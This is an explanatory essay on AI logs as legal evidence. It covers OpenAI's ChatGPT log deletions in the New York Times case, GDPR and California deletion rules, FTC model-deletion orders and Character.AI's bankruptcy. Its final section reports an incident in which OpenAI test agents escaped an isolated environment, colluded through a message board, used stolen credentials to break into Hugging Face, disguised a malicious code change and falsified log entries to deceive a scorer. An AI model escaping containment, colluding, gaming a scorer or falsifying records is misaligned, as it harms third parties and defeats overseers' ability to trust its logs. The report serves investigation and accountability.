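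The public filings don't show that OpenAI trained a model on either collection. In May 2026 OpenAI said the larger collection had been available since April 2025 on a computer where the publishers could inspect training data. But OpenAI had set up that inspection for the lawsuit, so the collection's location doesn't show how OpenAI had used it. Building a filter is a way to improve a product, but it isn't the same as using the logs to update a model.

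OpenAI had opposed producing these logs, saying they were incomplete and unrepresentative and came from the same pool of conversations as the sample of 20 million. The publishers replied that if the larger collection had been available for a year, OpenAI had no reason to spend months fighting its production. They argued that OpenAI either hadn't realized what it had produced or had hidden the fact.

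The Giraffe logs fit the keep-or-delete model, in which a company is more likely to keep records its engineers can use. They fit less well with the idea that OpenAI kept only what would help it in court, because OpenAI assembled the larger collection before the lawsuit, from a period when regurgitation was probably more common.

According to the publishers, however, the collections contain no examples of *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages and uses them in its answer. The publishers say that OpenAI also copied their articles in this way, and they rely mainly on the sample of 20 million logs to support that claim.

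### The requests for sanctions

By January 2026 the publishers were seeking sanctions for the deletions. They alleged that OpenAI had destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after The Times sued, and that it took them 11 months to find out. An Ars Technica report, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, describes their theory that the deleted chats were the most likely to contain copied articles, because people using ChatGPT to get around a paywall would set their chats to delete.

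The publishers also alleged that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions and destroyed billions of others. Their motion often mentions compression and deletion together, but compressed logs still exist, and OpenAI retrieved the sample of 20 million logs from compressed storage. OpenAI says it cannot recover the deleted logs.

OpenAI called the threat of spoliation sanctions "frivolous." It said that it had taken reasonable steps, that its policies were public, and that it had told The Times about them in early 2024. It also argued that no evidence showed the deleted chats were relevant.

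The publishers accuse OpenAI of preserving evidence that helped its defense more carefully than other evidence. They say that soon after The Times sued, OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, for the examples of regurgitation in the complaint. Finding them could help OpenAI, which says the publishers got such results by manipulating prompts, including with threats of "thermonuclear war." OpenAI says it ran a limited search of recent ChatGPT chats for accounts connected to the complaints because it had a duty to preserve relevant data. It was reasonable to look for those records, which were plainly relevant, but it is harder to decide how many other users' chats OpenAI should have kept.

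On July 9, 2026, the publishers filed a broader motion about OpenAI's ability to search its logs. In May 2025, Monaco had declared that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would need to design one. Wang later found that he was not properly prepared for his first *deposition*, a session of sworn questioning before trial, and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed it. She ordered a second, held in April 2026. The publishers say he then admitted that OpenAI had built tools to search more than 80 million de-identified chats. The central passages of his testimony are blacked out.

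Monaco's statements may be less contradictory than the publishers suggest. The Giraffe logs amount to about 0.15% of 60 billion records, and OpenAI had already prepared them for testing. Searching everything in compressed storage would be a much larger job. But the publishers had also asked OpenAI to do something easier and search each month's chats before deleting or compressing them. OpenAI replied that it could run only simple text searches on its 30-day tables and couldn't search them for all the publishers' works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at 10.8 million. The public filings don't establish whether the Giraffe tools could have handled a monthly search on that scale. If they could have, OpenAI's explanation for deleting or compressing the chats without searching them would be much weaker.

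The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs. They also want her to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use of their work, to tell the jury so, and to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They are also asking for their legal costs.

Much of the motion relies on alleged violations of Wang's orders. A judge can punish disobedience without finding the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest sanctions, so a company that ignores a specific order takes a bigger legal risk than one that forgets to suspend automatic deletion.

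OpenAI responded to the publishers' sanctions motion in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the publishers had mischaracterized events and based their request on routine discovery practices. Separately, OpenAI has accused The Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

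No ruling on the July motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Wang has criticized OpenAI's redactions and its conduct at the first deposition, but the claim that the company destroyed logs to keep them from the publishers remains an allegation.

### Were the deleted chats different?

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule in its favor without a trial and used the sample of 20 million chats as evidence. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts got rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, according to the same brief. OpenAI's rate depends on counting the millions of chats in which nothing was copied, although the company had earlier objected that nearly all of its logs were irrelevant.

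Those rates describe only the chats that survived. Suppose that OpenAI deleted a third of all chats, as the publishers allege for the first month of the lawsuit, and that the sample correctly represents the rest. The overall rate then depends on what the deleted chats contained:

| Regurgitation in deleted chats | Overall rate per million chats | Compared with the sample's rate |
|---|---|---|
| As common as in kept chats | 1.2 | The same |
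| 10 times as common | 4.8 | 4 times as high |
| 100 times as common | 40.8 | 34 times as high |

Even in the last row, fewer than one chat in 20,000 would contain a copied passage. The deletions could make an estimate of the number of copies badly wrong, but regurgitation probably still wouldn't be an ordinary use of ChatGPT. The deletions therefore matter more to a claim about the total amount of copying than to OpenAI's argument that people rarely use ChatGPT this way.

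In May 2025 OpenAI proposed a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the ones it kept. It would draw one random sample from the conversations it normally kept and another from a pool that also included those it would otherwise have deleted, and experts would compare the two. OpenAI wanted the preservation order lifted as part of the deal, and the publishers refused. Wang later ordered sampling to investigate the deletions, for which OpenAI searched its 30-day tables. The publishers describe the results in their July motion, but those passages are blacked out in the public copy. The results could be the best available evidence on whether the deletions changed what the surviving logs show.

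The sample also changed after the two sides agreed on it. The news plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced over a million chats because it had kept deleting them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They describe the total as 10% of the sample, though these figures seem to add up to about 9%. Their expert concluded that the final sample contained too few chats in which ChatGPT used web pages.

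If that is right, the sample could be reasonable evidence about regurgitation from training data but poor evidence about copying from the web. This could happen even if nobody picked out harmful chats. A similar processing error in an agent's logs could remove the runs with the most complicated tool calls, which may be the ones an investigator most needs.

Experiments can fill part of the gap by showing what a model can produce, though they can't show what users received. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to make OpenAI's models repeat articles. OpenAI says the experts obtained partial copies of less than 2.6% of the works tested, using methods no ordinary user would try.

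The case offers little evidence about the business sessions in which most agent accidents would occur. The publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs, and they say OpenAI told them it doesn't possess or control its enterprise customers' chats. A company like the broadband firm in the refund case would probably run its agent through one of these services. If the company hadn't kept its own log, the model's developer might have nothing to give the customer either.

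## Can privacy law require deletion of a record that is evidence?

Privacy law usually can't require deletion of a record while someone needs it for a legal claim. European and Californian privacy law both let a company refuse to delete personal data needed for a lawsuit. But this permission covers only the lawsuit, so a company that keeps a log as evidence needs a separate justification for training on it. Before anyone has a claim, privacy law can require deletion, and companies delete many logs at that stage.

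### The refund log under the GDPR

Suppose the broadband company in the refund case operated in Dublin. Its log contains an employee's email address and the names and account numbers of 400 customers, so the GDPR applies. Three principles in Article 5 limit what the company can do with the log.

*Purpose limitation* allows a company to collect personal data only for specific purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. The company recorded the run for operations and to check its billing, and using the log in court is a different purpose. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar change in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023). A client disputed the hours on a builder's bill and wanted to see the builder's staff register, which Swedish law required for tax inspections. The court held that a judge could order disclosure, but had to weigh the interests of the workers listed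 in the register and consider protections such as *pseudonymization*, which replaces names with codes.

*Data minimization* limits data to what the purpose requires. To answer one customer's claim, the company needs her entry, the agent's instructions and reasoning, and its tool calls, but it may not need the other 399 names. Her lawyer, however, wants proof that nobody has altered the file. The company could meet both needs by locking the original away and giving her a copy with codes in place of the other names. If the two sides disagreed, an expert could compare the copy with the original.

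Under the GDPR's *storage limitation* principle, a company can't keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose they were collected for requires, but the law sets no fixed period. For example, according to the law firm CMS, once both sides have fulfilled a contract, the company must erase the related data unless another law requires it to keep them.

A company might want to keep every log in case somebody sues. One of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data is a *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this interest must be real and present rather than speculative. The customer's letter on day 20 clearly gives the company such an interest. On day 1, the company knows only that some run will eventually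 cause a dispute. Companies often keep invoices until the legal deadline for suing has passed, but keeping every line of millions of agent runs that long would be harder to justify.

### Who can stop a deletion?

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data. Suppose that on day 25 another of the 400 recipients asks the company to erase his details from the log. The company can refuse to the extent that it needs them for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims," an exception in Article 17(3)(e). Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists this exception in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The claim doesn't have to be his, but the exception covers only data needed for the claim, so the company couldn't use it to keep the rest of his account history.

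Article 17(3)(e) lets the company keep the log but doesn't oblige it to. Article 18, however, lets the customer demand that the company keep data that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. As Bird & Bird's *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing* points out, a company might therefore have to maintain storage for former customers.

Lawyers call this *restriction of processing*. The company can store the restricted data but can otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. Training is not one of these purposes, though the company could argue that teaching the agent to reject outdated lists protects other customers' rights. That argument is weak because the company could teach the same lesson with an invented list.

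The customer has to make her demand before the company deletes the log, and she may not know that a log exists. She can find out by requesting a copy of her own data under Article 15. In a 2023 case, *FT v DW*, the Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them in order to sue the dentist. An access request can therefore work as a limited, inexpensive form of discovery before any lawsuit, although the company may withhold other people's details and trade secrets.

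### When the order comes from abroad

Suppose instead that the model's developer is an American company whose Irish subsidiary stores the log. The customer sues the developer in California, where a judge orders the company to preserve the log and later to produce it.

The GDPR's exception to erasure for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims has no such limit and probably covers a lawsuit abroad, so the developer can preserve this log fairly safely. That exception is harder to apply to an order as broad as the one that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, because a company must show that keeping the data is necessary, and most of those users had no connection with the lawsuit.

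Article 48 of the GDPR also complicates producing the log in California. Under that article, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Companies can still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, and Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. In its 2018 guidelines on Article 49, the EDPB accepted that these transfers could include those made for American pretrial discovery. But it said they should be occasional, and advised companies to consider first whether anonymous or pseudonymized data would be enough. The EDPB completed separate guidelines on Article 48 in June 2025, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB links cross-border data-transfer rules with AI skills and governance capacity* (2026).

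A coded copy of one refund run could meet these conditions fairly easily. Millions of conversations would be much harder to justify, but an American judge may order their production anyway. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, though the judge should weigh the other country's interests. The developer could then face sanctions in California for withholding the log and a fine in Ireland for sending too much of it. Redactions and confidentiality orders usually offer a way to avoid both penalties, which is one reason to negotiate them before engineers copy any files.

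### Why a legal hold is not permission to train

The EDPB's three-step test for relying on a legitimate interest shows why training and evidence need separate grounds:

| Step | Keeping the refund log for the lawsuit | Training on the refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a legitimate interest? | Yes, defending against an actual claim | Probably, because the agent made a mistake that the company wants to prevent |
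| Is using the data necessary? | Yes, for the parts relevant to the claim | Doubtful, because names and account numbers add nothing to the lesson |
| Do the interests of the people in the log outweigh it? | Probably not, since people expect companies to keep records of a dispute | Possibly, especially if nobody told them their billing records could train a model |

For the third step, the EDPB emphasizes what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company and what it told them. A broadband customer might expect the company to examine a wrong refund, but she probably wouldn't expect it to pass her account number to another firm's training team.

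A company can have valid grounds both to train on a log and to keep it as evidence, and it may have trained on the log lawfully before the dispute began. But it would be a mistake to treat the litigation hold as a new source of training data. The company might be tempted to do so because lawsuits tend to involve serious failures, which are rare and useful in training, so it should keep held logs where its retraining pipeline can't read them.

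If a company removes every detail that could identify someone, the GDPR no longer applies and the company can train on what remains. Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC, reported in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that new EDPB guidelines on anonymous data take account of a 2025 Court of Justice judgment, *EDPS v SRB*. The court accepted that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who can't work out whom the data describe. The data remain personal for a company that holds the key. The EDPB adopted *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) at the same time, but those concern data that developers collect from the internet. The 2024 opinion is still the closest guidance for a company's own logs.

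Regulators also have to decide what happens to a model that a company trained unlawfully. If the same company uses the model and it still contains personal data, the EDPB says regulators should assess case by case whether the unlawful training makes that use unlawful too. If another company uses it, they should ask whether that company checked how the developer trained it. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect whether its later use is lawful. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data from it is insignificant.

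Under the rule on anonymous models, a company that trained on a log it should never have used could delete the log and keep using the model, provided it could show that the model was anonymous. But a regulator could still punish the original training, and the EDPB's opinion includes erasing the model among the possible measures.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks the package's progress. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

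The Council's version would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, allowing companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that developers often rely on this ground already, but its use has been legally contested, and the new article would settle the dispute. Companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and people could still object. The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* also notes that a legitimate interest can already support AI development in some cases.

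The privacy group noyb, which often brings cases against technology companies, disagrees. In *AI* (2026), it argues that the article would automatically put AI companies' interests above users' rights, and that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen's reading seems to fit the article's structure better, since the legal ground the article relies on includes a balancing test. But noyb has a point in practice, because a regulator may find it harder to stop training that the law expressly describes as a legitimate interest.

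White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data. A new Article 25a would confirm that coded data aren't personal data for an outside company that can't identify anyone from them. If the broadband company sent the developer coded logs without the key, the developer might then be free to train on them. A company that only processes data on another's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

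Two other changes could affect evidence. A company that found health data or other sensitive data in its training set would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output. A careless engineer could then delete the only record of a medical agent's mistake, which is another reason to store evidence separately. The Council would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, though Cornelißen notes that its press release doesn't make clear how much easier. If companies could refuse requests from people who were planning to sue, customers would lose one of the cheapest ways to obtain a log.

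None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the Parliament expected to agree its own in February 2027. That date may slip, since *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of a split within its largest political group. Even if the Council's text passed, a log under an Article 18 restriction would presumably stay out of training, because a legal ground for training doesn't lift the restriction.

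### California's wider exceptions

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask larger businesses to delete personal information that those businesses collected from them. This right is narrower than the European one, which covers data from any source. A customer's account number would qualify, but a sentence that the agent wrote about her might not, because the business generated it instead of collecting it from her.

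The Act doesn't prevent a business from complying with a court order or from bringing or defending a legal claim. It also has exceptions with no direct equivalent in Article 17. A business can keep information that it reasonably needs to find and repair errors in how its product works, or for internal uses that fit what the customer would expect. A Californian broadband company could therefore keep the refund log to fix the agent even if nobody sued. It could perhaps argue that retraining the agent counts as a repair, though it would struggle to show that it needed the customers' names to do so.

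Under California's regulations, a business that refuses a deletion request because of an exception must delete everything the exception doesn't cover, and can't use what it keeps for any other purpose. If it keeps a log only because of a lawsuit, it can't train on that log. This resembles the European restriction, but California has no counterpart to Article 18 for a customer who wants the log kept, so the customer must rely on the business's duty to preserve evidence.

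| What happens | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for deletion when nobody has a claim and the company no longer needs the log | The company must usually delete her data | The company must usually delete what it collected from her |
| The company still wants the log to repair the agent | It needs a legal ground, which her interests may outweigh | It may use the exception for repairing errors |
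| Another customer has threatened to sue | The company can keep what the claim requires | The same |
| The suing customer wants the log kept | She can demand it under Article 18 | She must rely on the duty to preserve |
| The company refused deletion because of the lawsuit and now wants to train on the log | It needs a separate ground, and usually consent if the data are restricted | It can't use the log for training |

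### Europe's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep logs from AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the *deployer*, the company that uses the system.

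These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 because the necessary technical standards were late, among other reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for systems in the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring;
- August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

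The rules will generally not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Regulators may therefore have to decide whether retraining an agent counts as a significant design change.

The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so its operator could still delete its logs after 30 days. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk, so the six-month minimum would stop the company from training on a log and deleting it the same day. The minimum would also give a rejected applicant time to complain, but six months may be too short to reveal a slight bias in the agent's rejections. Article 12 requires a record of events, not necessarily the model's written reasoning, so a company could comply with a log that shows the rejection but not how the agent reached it.

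The six-month minimum doesn't apply where other laws provide otherwise, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law. An applicant still probably can't have a log erased after a week, because the duty to keep it is a legal obligation under EU law, and the right to erasure has an exception for such obligations. Keeping a log to meet this duty, or for a lawsuit, doesn't give permission to train on it.

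### Alexa and orders to delete models

In May 2023, the US Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely unless a parent asked the company to delete them, and that even then it sometimes kept the transcripts. The recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept them partly for this purpose, in violation of a law that limits how long companies can hold children's data.

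Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and some recordings, and barred it from creating or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. In the keep-or-delete model, a record's training value protects it from deletion. The Alexa complaint shows the drawback of this protection, because a company may keep recordings it finds useful long after the family wants them deleted.

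The Alexa settlement mainly concerned the data, but the FTC has also made companies delete models and algorithms built with data. In a settlement announced the same day, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that the FTC alleged its staff had reviewed unlawfully. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photographs from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, which Rite Aid disputed. A 2024 order required the software company Avast to delete algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from users' browsing histories.

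The FTC's deletion orders weaken a company's reason to train first and delete later, because the company may lose the model as well as the log. But deleting a model can destroy evidence. A customer whom Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly identified might need her photograph and the exact algorithm to prove the error. The orders usually let a company keep material it must preserve for pending litigation. That helps a customer who has already sued, but not necessarily one who learns about the mistake a year later.

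### Who keeps the evidence when a company is sold?

Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots, and had argued in one that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' conversations.

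In early December a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) said the service would keep running and user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Excluding minors' data from a bankrupt company's asset sale is a sensible privacy measure, since children's intimate conversations shouldn't be sold. But in a lawsuit over harm to a child, that child's conversations may be the most important evidence. A family with an unresolved claim could lose its case if the company deletes them, but keeping them requires somebody to pay for the servers and remember the litigation hold after most of the staff have left.

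Penalties are a poor safeguard when the company is bankrupt. A court can sanction it for losing evidence, but there may be little money to collect, so the expected penalty in the keep-or-delete model falls close to zero. The buyer may have no duty to preserve the adult users' chats, because someone who buys assets in bankruptcy often doesn't take on the company's liability for past harm, and the buyer may not expect to be sued over the chats. Old conversations could then be valuable to the buyer only for improving the product.

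Before the sale closes, a bankruptcy judge could order someone to preserve the records relevant to known claims, restrict the minors' data to the parties to a lawsuit, and set aside money for storage. An engineer should record the files' hashes and explain the log format in writing before anyone moves them. Otherwise, the families could receive complete records that no remaining employee can interpret or authenticate.

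### When privacy is a convenient reason

Keeping records only briefly is often the best privacy protection, because hackers can't steal a deleted conversation and employees can't read it out of curiosity. The case for deletion is strongest when a company sets a schedule before any dispute, applies it equally to records of successes and failures, and deletes even the copies it finds useful. The case is also strong when a user has asked for the deletion and nobody else has a claim that depends on the record.

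Once somebody has a legal claim, privacy is rarely a good reason to delete the log, because the company can restrict access, replace names with codes and stop all other uses. If it deletes the log anyway, it should have to explain why those measures weren't enough. Saying that the GDPR required the deletion would be unconvincing, because Article 17 has an exception for data needed for legal claims.

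The logs a company keeps can show that privacy isn't its main reason for deleting others. Suppose it deletes ordinary runs after 30 days, citing privacy, but keeps successful runs for two years to train the next model. The log of a failed refund contains no more personal information than the log of a successful one, so privacy can't explain why the company keeps one longer. A lawyer could make the same point about a company that let dozens of engineers read its users' chats but told a court that the chats were too sensitive for one expert to examine under a confidentiality order.

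A company will often have mixed motives for deleting logs. An executive might choose a 30-day deletion schedule because it protects customers, saves money and leaves less for plaintiffs to find. A court can't easily separate these motives, but it can ask whose privacy the company is protecting. If the suing customer wants the log kept, the company can hardly cite her privacy as a reason to delete it. It could cite the privacy of the other 399 recipients, but replacing their names with codes would protect them almost as well as deletion.

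## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about agent logs as evidence?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' logs record OpenAI's internal tests, not customers' sessions, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Privacy was therefore a much weaker reason to withhold these logs than to withhold ChatGPT conversations, but the logs could still contain trade secrets, stolen credentials and working attack methods.

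Outside researchers obtained more than a thousand of the logs within three weeks. State attorneys general have demanded records of the incident, and California says it received very little.

### How a test became a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model has to attack a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages on a shared software service, and they reached the internet through the same service. They then used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found online.

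OpenAI's technical report gives several dates that could matter in court:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that the shared service was compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage.
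- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- From July 11 to 13, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to a faster response. It also says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't see in early July how significant the message board was, although on-call staff had already identified it in June. Wagner described a similar problem at manufacturers whose safety information was scattered among divisions. A court may have to decide how much of what the on-call staff knew counts as OpenAI's knowledge.

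The May messages came from training runs, and OpenAI says it trained its research agents while the message board and internet access were available. That doesn't establish that OpenAI trained anything on the July logs.

### Which transcripts did the researchers see?

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 trajectories, which METR calls transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The researchers also had a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

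For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

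The original search was a sensible way to reconstruct the attack, but it couldn't show how common such behavior was, because a search for signs of intrusion mostly finds intruders. Even with the larger set, the answer depends on which agents one counts:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began | Over 90% |
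| About 1,200 that used the board at any time in the period | About 58% |
| All the agents OpenAI launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |

METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the number in the last row is an assumption. A plaintiff could honestly quote the first row, and OpenAI could honestly quote the last. Neither set of transcripts shows what agents did if they never found the board, and some of those agents may have cheated in other ways.

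The researchers revised their report substantially after each return visit. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. An expert witness with only the first 285 transcripts could have made the same mistake in testimony.

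The agents' reasoning also corrected the early explanation of the attack, which was that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Without the chain of thought, the downloads would have looked like theft of an answer key, and an ordinary log export would probably have left the early explanation uncorrected.

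### Missing times and missing actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them instead and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

Estimated times are good enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack over several hours. They are less useful for proving which of two actions a minute apart came first. For example, if a lawyer wanted to show that an agent kept going after it received a warning, a small error in the estimate could put the warning and the agent's actions in the wrong order.

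To estimate how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. An estimate based on 100 messages is fairly rough. If 91 of them had matched, the usual margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

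Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. An unknown fraction also seem to have been cut off early. METR warns that the agents' experiments could change or delete relevant data, so the gaps may not be random. An agent that caused serious damage may have been more likely to lose the record of how it did so.

Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By July 19, they had gained administrator access to the system running the board, so they could probably have edited it. METR saw agents try to change or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks significant alteration is unlikely, but the week's delay means it can't be completely ruled out.

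About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. This was a reasonable safety measure, and encrypting a model preserves it. But the researchers investigating the attack couldn't rerun the model to see whether it would attack again, or change its instructions to see how that affected its behavior. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5%.

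### Entries that the agents falsified

The researchers' search found 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some log entries. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because the search missed at least one case the researchers already knew about.

All the falsified entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer and weren't thinking about human investigators. The researchers looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. A successful attempt might leave nothing to find, but METR argues that there is a large gap between these crude tests and perfect deception, and that if the agents had attempted more serious falsification, some intermediate cases would probably have turned up. This is a good argument for trusting the general account of the attack,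 but a weaker one for trusting any single line of a transcript.

The rules on authentication mostly address what happens to a file after a computer saves it. A false entry would still pass a hash check if nobody changed it later. If the refund agent had falsified the entry showing which list it opened, the payment processor's records couldn't have revealed it.

Investigators in the Hugging Face case could compare several independent records, more than most office accidents will leave. They could trace a message on the board to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and Hugging Face had its own logs. The transcripts, for example, match Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on July 13.

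The agents' reasoning gave investigators another way to check the logs, because the agents made no apparent effort to falsify it, even though one wondered in writing whether its thoughts were being logged. METR isn't sure why. It suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, accidental training on the chain of thought could deprive investigators of one of their best ways to detect a falsified log.

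### Who can read a billion words?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a century of full-time work to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing for this and raised its usual limits on speed.

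The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

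METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the transcripts but doubts that it would have noticed one. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential logs.

A court would have the same difficulty with less help. An injured person who won access to all 1,300 transcripts might be unable to pay for the analysis, and the defendant would probably question any conclusion an AI system drew from the transcripts. A company could therefore obstruct a plaintiff by handing over more genuine, complete logs than the plaintiff could analyze.

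### What OpenAI's terms allowed

OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and how the agents reasoned, worked together and hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behavior. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the research model would have generated training data for other models were out of scope.

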